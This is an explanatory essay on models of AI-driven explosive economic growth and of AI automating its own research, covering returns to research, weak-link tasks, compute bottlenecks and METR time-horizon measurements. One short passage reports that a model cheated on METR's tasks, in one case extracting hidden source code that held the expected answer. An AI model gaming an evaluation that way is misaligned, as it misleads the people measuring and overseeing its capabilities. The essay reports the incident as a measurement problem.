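Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asks whether the world could see *explosive growth* by 2100, which he defines as output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would double about every two years and eight months. He argues that over the past 10,000 years labour, capital and technology were all *accumulable*, meaning that more output led to more of each. This is the loop in Kremer's model, and the demographic transition removed labour from it. AI would be a form of labour that people can build out of output, as they build factories.

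Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a condition for when this produces a blow-up. In their model output is $Y = AK^d$, where $K$ includes AI workers and $d$ measures the returns to having more of everything physical. If the economy spends an amount $R$ on research, technology improves at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the returns to research effort and $\beta$ for how fast ideas get harder to find, so the returns ratio is $\lambda/\beta$. Growth is hyperbolic if

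$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + d > 1$$

They take a returns ratio of about 0.32 from American data, which means doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%. At this ratio, growth is hyperbolic if $d$ is above 0.68.

While people do the work, $K$ contains only machines and buildings. These account for roughly a third of all income, so $d$ is about a third and the sum is about 0.65. Once AI can replace workers, doubling $K$ doubles both the equipment and the workforce. That brings $d$ close to 1 and the sum to about 1.32, so doubling every input gives about 2.5 times the output.

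Land and energy could keep $d$ lower, because people can't make more of them at will. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land is built up, and that the planet receives roughly a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Even if production never became more efficient, output could still ramp up about 100-fold before reaching a ceiling. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years.

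Explosive growth in this literature can be exponential, without output becoming infinite in finite time. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy with no technological progress, in which companies buy more AI workers. They estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and that an AI worker with that capacity would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. If people invest a fifth of output, the economy then grows exponentially at about 30% a year. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computing power, growth is still exponential, but the same formula gives a rate of only 6%.

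Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

### Complementary tasks and weak links

The condition with the shares $a$ and $b$ assumes that enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, tasks are *complements*, and output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some of them. Economists call the scarce tasks *weak links*.

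Take ten equally important tasks with $\sigma = \tfrac12$. If $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ are the amounts of each task that the economy performs, output is

$$Y = \frac{10}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_{10}}}$$

At first every $x$ is 1, so output is also 1. Machines then speed up nine of the ten tasks. If those nine become ten times as fast, output rises to 5.3. If they become a hundred times as fast, it rises to 9.2. Even with infinitely fast machines, it only reaches 10.

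The limit depends heavily on $\sigma$. If a fraction $f$ of tasks stays the same and the others become infinitely fast, output rises by a factor of $(1/f)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation also lets the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones. With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times as many people and other resources, which raises output by another factor of ten.

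| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Gain with the last 10% of tasks fixed | Gain if freed resources move to them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

A bounded gain can still produce explosive growth for a while. For example, a 100-fold increase averages more than 30% growth a year if it takes less than about 17.5 years.

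The pace of automation also shapes the curve. Suppose machines take over another 1% of the original tasks each year, they are infinitely fast, $\sigma$ is ½, and freed resources move to the remaining tasks. Output quadruples over the first 50 years, then quadruples again in the year when automation goes from 98% to 99%. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows exponentially. Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy, which settles at 2% growth a year with about two thirds of income still going to labour. Automation could therefore have been going on for two centuries without making growth accelerate.

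Some economists expect the tasks left after partial automation to determine how fast the economy grows. Computers now do about $10^{11}$ times as many operations per second as in the 1940s, but growth hasn't accelerated. Power stations, by contrast, have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. If producing energy is essential, a superintelligent AI would face the same limit.

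A blow-up in intelligence therefore need not cause a blow-up in output. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose cognitive ability becomes infinite through self-improvement and which also invents better ways to do physical work. They let physical productivity improve at a speed proportional to cognitive ability raised to a power $\gamma$. They write that physical productivity then explodes too for any positive $\gamma$, but it does so only if $\gamma$ is large enough. Suppose that cognitive ability is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at time 1, and that everything else is fixed. Physical productivity then becomes infinite at time 1 only if $\gamma$ is at least 1. If $\gamma$ is ½, its rate of improvement becomes infinite at time 1, but its total gain by then is only 2 units.

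### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much weak links matter. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far companies had automated each one by a given date. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost, because machines would have kept improving but only at the same third of the tasks.

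These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If companies really automated tasks at half the measured rate, the gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points a year. The paper is a preliminary draft, with a warning that the numbers may change.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy that spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines much more than people, companies switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper, and the same machines then help to produce both goods and ideas. One version continues the pattern of American private business. The other lets machines in the whole economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people is 9.5 points a year. They set $\sigma$ at 0.3 and vary how much of the work machines can eventually do:

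| Tasks that people keep in the long run | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks | growth rises for decades, then falls towards a low rate | the same, but much sooner |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | growth climbs towards 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |
| None after some date | infinite income, but not this century | infinite income before 2060 |

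The private-business version produces a ramp in two of its three cases and a blow-up in the third, but the three curves are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the computer version, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

In the middle row, the shape depends on a single number, $\Phi$, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into still more output through new ideas and machines. If the population grows at a rate $n$, income per person eventually grows at

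$$g_y = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

With population growth of 1% a year and $\Phi = 0.95$, the paper's value for private business, this gives a growth rate of 19% a year. If $\Phi$ is above 1, growth cannot settle at a constant rate, and income reaches infinity in finite time. For the computer industry, $\Phi$ is about 2.

### Which parameters the two sides disagree about

Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to hold growth back for decades, while Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not. The difficulty of finding ideas doesn't explain this gap, because Jones and Tonetti's values imply a returns ratio of one third, almost the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32.

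Their values for *substitutability* differ more. Erdil and Besiroglu consider elasticities from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on estimates for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for individual tasks, because they also reflect companies' freedom to move tasks from people to machines. They also point out that the share of income that pays for computers in American business has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has increased enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing can't replace the other things that businesses need.

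This is good evidence that $\sigma$ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether $\sigma$ is 0.3 or 0.5. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for $\Phi$ in terms of measured growth, the rate of automation and $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, private business comes out just below the threshold of 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and the other inputs unchanged, $\Phi$ is 1.3 and the ramp becomes a blow-up. Halving the measured automation rate instead lowers $\Phi$ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3% a year. So even if one accepts the model, the data can't settle the long-run shape of growth.

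The two sides also disagree about how many tasks machines will take over, and how soon. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if infinitely productive machines took over cognitive work that now accounts for a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth. This leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they made up half the workforce, moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally good at them, the same model would give a one-off gain of nearly 50%, which is still far from an explosion. Jones (2026) therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

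Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses another version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth.

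Laws could also reserve some tasks for people, for instance in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades with so much money at stake. They point out that England restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers still took machines, workers and blueprints abroad. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those restrictions failed due to demand from other countries, whereas a country that reserves a job for people only has to control what happens within its own borders.

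Aghion and colleagues raise one objection that doesn't depend on any of these parameters. If each invention is replaced almost immediately, companies have no time to profit from it. They may then stop paying for the research that still needs people, and growth could slow.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether an acceleration of this kind has already begun. He considers the key question to be how easily information can replace conventional inputs. *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital can gradually replace labour, and growth accelerates even though the pace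 of innovation stays constant.

The curve here is a ramp, although Nordhaus calls it a singularity. Once capital does nearly all the work, output is proportional to capital multiplied by productivity, which grows at a fixed rate. This is the Type I model, so output is finite at every date.

He derived six signs that should appear as an economy approaches such an acceleration, and compared them with economic data:

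- Productivity should grow faster and faster.
- Wages should do the same.
- Capital's share of income should approach 100%.
- Capital goods should become much cheaper.
- The stock of capital should grow relative to output.
- Information technology should make up more and more of that stock.

Four of the six had the wrong sign. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock were both rising, but slowly. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the results as suggesting that a singularity will not come before 2100. Nordhaus published a revised version of the paper in an economics journal in 2021.

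Jones and Tonetti's more recent figures are mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would take about 150 more years to reach 100%. But the share of income that goes to computers is falling, which points in the opposite direction.

A rise in capital's share of income is a useful warning of a singularity only if $\sigma$ is above 1. When tasks are complements, machines take over more of the work but also make it cheaper, and the two effects can cancel out. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share stays constant for 150 years while growth speeds up. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's computer version, it stays near 37% even as income approaches infinity. If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, an economy could approach a singularity without any rise in capital's share.

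## Models of AI improving AI research

An economy may need decades to automate its weak links, but a single AI company could complete a much smaller loop sooner by having its AI systems do the research behind their successors. Most models of this loop hold the number of chips fixed and look only at software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind an AI system. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain this focus in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by noting that a company can put better software to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

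### From Jones's law to the feedback exponent

The models start from a law of idea production that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent $\beta$ is positive if ideas get harder to find. In that case, with a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1-\beta$, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

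Now let AI systems do all the research. Let $A$ be the efficiency of their software, measured as the research work they do per unit of computing power. A company with computing power $C$ then has a workforce of $L = CA$, and putting this into Jones's law gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ fixed, this is the power-law equation with a feedback exponent of $r = 1+\lambda-\beta$. The exponent is above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Since $\beta$ is positive, that is the same as saying that the returns ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. (Chan and colleagues use the letter $r$ for the ratio.)

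Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.2 and $r$ is 1.1. Swapping the two values gives a ratio of 0.83 and an $r$ of 0.9.

| Time since AI took over | Ratio 0.83 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 3 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 years | 80 times | 243 times | 2,900 times |
| 9.1 years | 1,024 times | 22,000 times | infinite |

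At a ratio of 0.83, efficiency still improves a thousandfold in nine years, but the doubling time rises from under eight months to fifteen months and keeps rising.

The takeover could also produce a one-off increase in speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a human a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so this would be a large increase in $L$. It would raise the growth rate at once, but it would not change $\lambda$ or $\beta$, which determine the shape of the curve.

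### Estimating the returns ratio

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether the returns ratio for AI software is above 1, and thought that it might well be. The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio follows from growth rates. Dividing Jones's law by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If this rate has stayed constant for years while research effort grew, then $L^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ must have grown equally fast. With $g_A$ and $g_L$ for the growth rates of efficiency and effort, this means that

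$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this shortcut in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, counting both staff and computing power as effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, and staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The table shows the ratio for each combination.

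| Yearly growth in efficiency | Ratio if effort triples | Ratio if effort doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 10-fold (training and all later improvements) | 2.10 | 3.32 |

So the ratio can land on either side of 1 depending on which published growth rates one picks.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research labour by the number of people publishing in a field. Its central estimates of the ratio for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one excludes a ratio below 1. The central estimates are all well above the ratio of about a third that economists find for the American economy as a whole, so AI software at least looks like an unusually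 productive field.

Chan and colleagues discuss several possible errors in such estimates. Computing power grew very fast in the same years, so some of the gains credited to better software may come from more chips, which would make the ratio too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make the ratio too low. The count of authors could skew the ratio in either direction, since a narrow definition of the field misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. The first error matters most here because the models hold the number of chips fixed.

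### How long the acceleration lasts

For their own forecast, Chan and colleagues average the estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, growth is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The same numbers imply a blow-up in month 19. Chan and colleagues don't expect that, because the returns ratio must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical and computational limits.

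Their $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas under Jones's law they would make at most twice as much. The value of $\lambda$ matters because the ratio determines whether the curve blows up, but the difference $\lambda-\beta$ determines how soon. The table keeps the ratio and the first doubling time fixed and varies only $\lambda$.

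| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Growth is ten times as fast | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | month 17 | month 19 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | month 23 | month 26 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | month 44 | month 49 |

A ceiling on software efficiency would end the growth in all three curves, but its height hardly affects how long the acceleration lasts. With the values in the first row, efficiency has risen a thousandfold by late in month 18 and a millionfold five weeks later.

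In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. One of the main unknowns is the ceiling on improvement, which they estimated by interviewing people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In the comments, one author agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

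Software is only one of the feedback loops. AI could also design better chips, and the income from AI could pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability that each loop could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These probabilities are judgements, and acceleration need not end in a singularity. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors does lead to a singularity, within six years. The loops reinforce one another, so together they can produce a singularity even if none is strong enough alone.

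### Efficiency is not intelligence

Efficiency is the quantity that becomes infinite in these equations. A company whose software becomes a thousand times as efficient can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they need not be any more intelligent. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that helped more.

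The estimates of the returns ratio don't quite match the model either. They mostly measure how little computing power it takes to *train* a system of a given ability, while the size of the workforce depends on how little it takes to *run* one. Better training can produce a more capable system on the same chips, so Chan and colleagues treat capability gains as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could understate the benefit of greater ability, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, or overstate it, if greater ability helps research only a little.

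### Fixed compute for experiments

The derivation above assumes that AI researchers have everything they need except more chips. But AI research consists largely of experiments, which also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments.

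Suppose researchers and experiments are strong complements and the number of experiments can't grow. Once there are enough AI researchers to plan and analyse every experiment, adding more has no effect. Research effort stops growing, and the feedback exponent falls from $1+\lambda-\beta$ to $1-\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1.01, growth would be slightly slower than linear.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed with relative prices. In the basic model, the two are substitutes, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI research can accelerate without more chips. In a second model, where useful experiments have to grow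 along with the largest training runs, they are complements.

In the second model, better software doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't increase the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest model. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten such experiments. If its software becomes twice as efficient, each experiment achieves twice as much, but so does the largest model, so the company can still run only ten experiments at that scale.

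The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do it. They might also use methods that need less computing power, or find improvements by reasoning alone. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

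Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $T$ is the computing power used for training. With $T$ fixed at 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising $A$ further has no effect, so capability would plateau even if there were a blow-up in software. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence, which is that companies may have found improvements for large models because they knew they would soon have more chips, and might have looked for different improvements if their chips had been fixed.

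None of this evidence is strong enough to decide between the two models. An easy test would be to ask research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Training time and parallel work

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more. In the 19-month forecast, the third doubling of efficiency takes only 2.6 months, so within a year software would have to improve faster than a company can train a new model with it. If every gain had to wait for a new training run of fixed length, Ord's condition on generation times would rule out the blow-up. Companies can shorten the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, and more efficient training would also save time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

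Another limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Jones's law assumes that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test improvements in several rounds.

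Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research and recombine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them, then limits progress. If coordination improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual blow-up still occurs. If coordination improves somewhat more slowly, the blow-up takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without further acceleration.

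AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. But this gain happens only once, while the workforce in the model keeps growing. A returns ratio above 1 is still necessary for a blow-up on fixed chips, but in Trammell's model it is no longer sufficient. Hardly anyone has studied when extra AI agents start to repeat one another's work. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period.

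### Thorstad's growth objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. He begins by arguing that sustained acceleration on this scale would be extraordinary, so its supporters need extraordinary evidence. Estimates of the returns ratio partly answer his objection, because they replace a philosophical argument with a measurable condition, but they don't meet his standard. The ranges are wide, and Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked the underlying equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

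He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. This is true, but the equation already includes it as $\beta$, and growth still blows up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Computer chips are a standard example of the problem. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so effort grew by about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. The returns ratio is therefore about 5, which means that chip research could still have accelerated if it had benefited fully from its own results, even though ideas became much harder to find.

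Thorstad's bottleneck argument is harder to answer. If progress needs improvements in many areas, the slowest one limits the overall pace. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version in which a system has two necessary processes and AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other process. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but nobody has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

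Data may be one such bottleneck. AI systems can now learn from their own attempts in areas like mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check the answer, but feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a *narrow* acceleration. Because the feedback loop needs only narrow skills, AI could get better and better at improving algorithms without any acceleration in its broader abilities or the economy.

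He is right that physical limits, such as energy and the size of transistors, must eventually stop the acceleration, and supporters of these models already accept this. Unless the limits are close, though, his objection has little bearing on the next few years.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Performance would then grow with the logarithm of efficiency, $A$. This alone doesn't rule out a blow-up, since $\log A$ becomes infinite when $A$ does, but the objection is stronger if the feedback depends on performance. Suppose that more efficient software makes AI researchers better instead of more numerous, and that their output rises only with $\log A$. Then $dA/dt$ is proportional to $(\log A)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$,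 and growth is eventually slower than exponential for any positive $\beta$. The objection therefore doesn't apply to a company that can turn efficiency into more researchers, unless it can't coordinate them or runs short of experiments.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

AI companies now report that AI does much of their research work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the share doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of every project instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go only 35% faster.

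Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. From past models, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so each point requires about 17% more efficiency. They set the returns ratio at 1, as described above, so the loop sustains its own acceleration only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least about 15%.

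The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no clear evidence that the earlier model made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. The loop therefore has a bit more than half the required strength. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

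The true figure is probably lower than 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and in a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Even a twofold gain gives only 4% per point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If the returns ratio is 2.1, as the highest estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold falls below 8%, and a 9% gain would pass it. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point.

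A loop that is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration can still make progress much faster. If the loop stays at its estimated strength and companies keep adding staff and chips at the current rate, efficiency in the same model eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop, but the growth is still exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which progress gets harder. If it is above 1, improvements compound across generations of AI. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

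Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a singularity either. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with the level of AI, $A$, when staff and chips are held fixed. If $A$ grows in proportion to $A\log A$, it meets that definition at every level but never becomes infinite. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for any acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their definition depends only on speed, so a ramp could meet it.

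That paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. This is not independent confirmation, since they cite Cunningham and colleagues for it, and Eth and Davidson are among the 22. Forecasters have been more cautious about speed. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%.

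Better estimates require figures that only the companies have. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing that much faster and efficiency is not, the returns ratio is lower than estimates from older data. Cunningham and colleagues could not check this because no company publishes how it divides its research budget among staff, experiments and AI researchers.

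## Reading the shape from measurements of AI progress

Without those company figures, we can still measure how fast AI systems improve, leaving aside the causes. The two main measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both show faster progress since about 2024, but we can't yet use either to distinguish an exponential from a super-exponential ramp or the early part of a blow-up.

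### METR's time horizons

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method that uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid professionals to do most of these tasks and averaged the times of their successful attempts. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

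GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 works alone, since AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

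*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is direct evidence against a blow-up, but it covers only models released up to March 2025, and the horizon has grown faster since.

How much growth has sped up depends on the starting date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days since 2024, so the change of tasks alone shortened that estimate by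 almost a fifth.

Doubling times that shrink as the starting year moves forward could result from continuous acceleration or from a single switch, around 2024, from one exponential to a steeper one. A single switch would produce this pattern because a later starting year leaves out more of the slow years.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the S-shaped curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and the trend from 2024 to the start of 2026 contained about eight, so the correction lengthens the doubling time by only about 4%.

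### How precise the horizons are

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are. Such an error could change the doubling time, and it could also make a straight trend look curved or a curved one look straight.

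The data are thinnest for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over three and a half doublings, or about 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The interval is this wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had only guessed the human time for many of those.

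When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

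*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November 2026, along with a warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still on an exponential path. That extends the trend past the old limit, but the early part of a slow blow-up would also look like a continuing exponential.

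### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since late 2024 the score has risen at a roughly steady rate of about 14 points a year.

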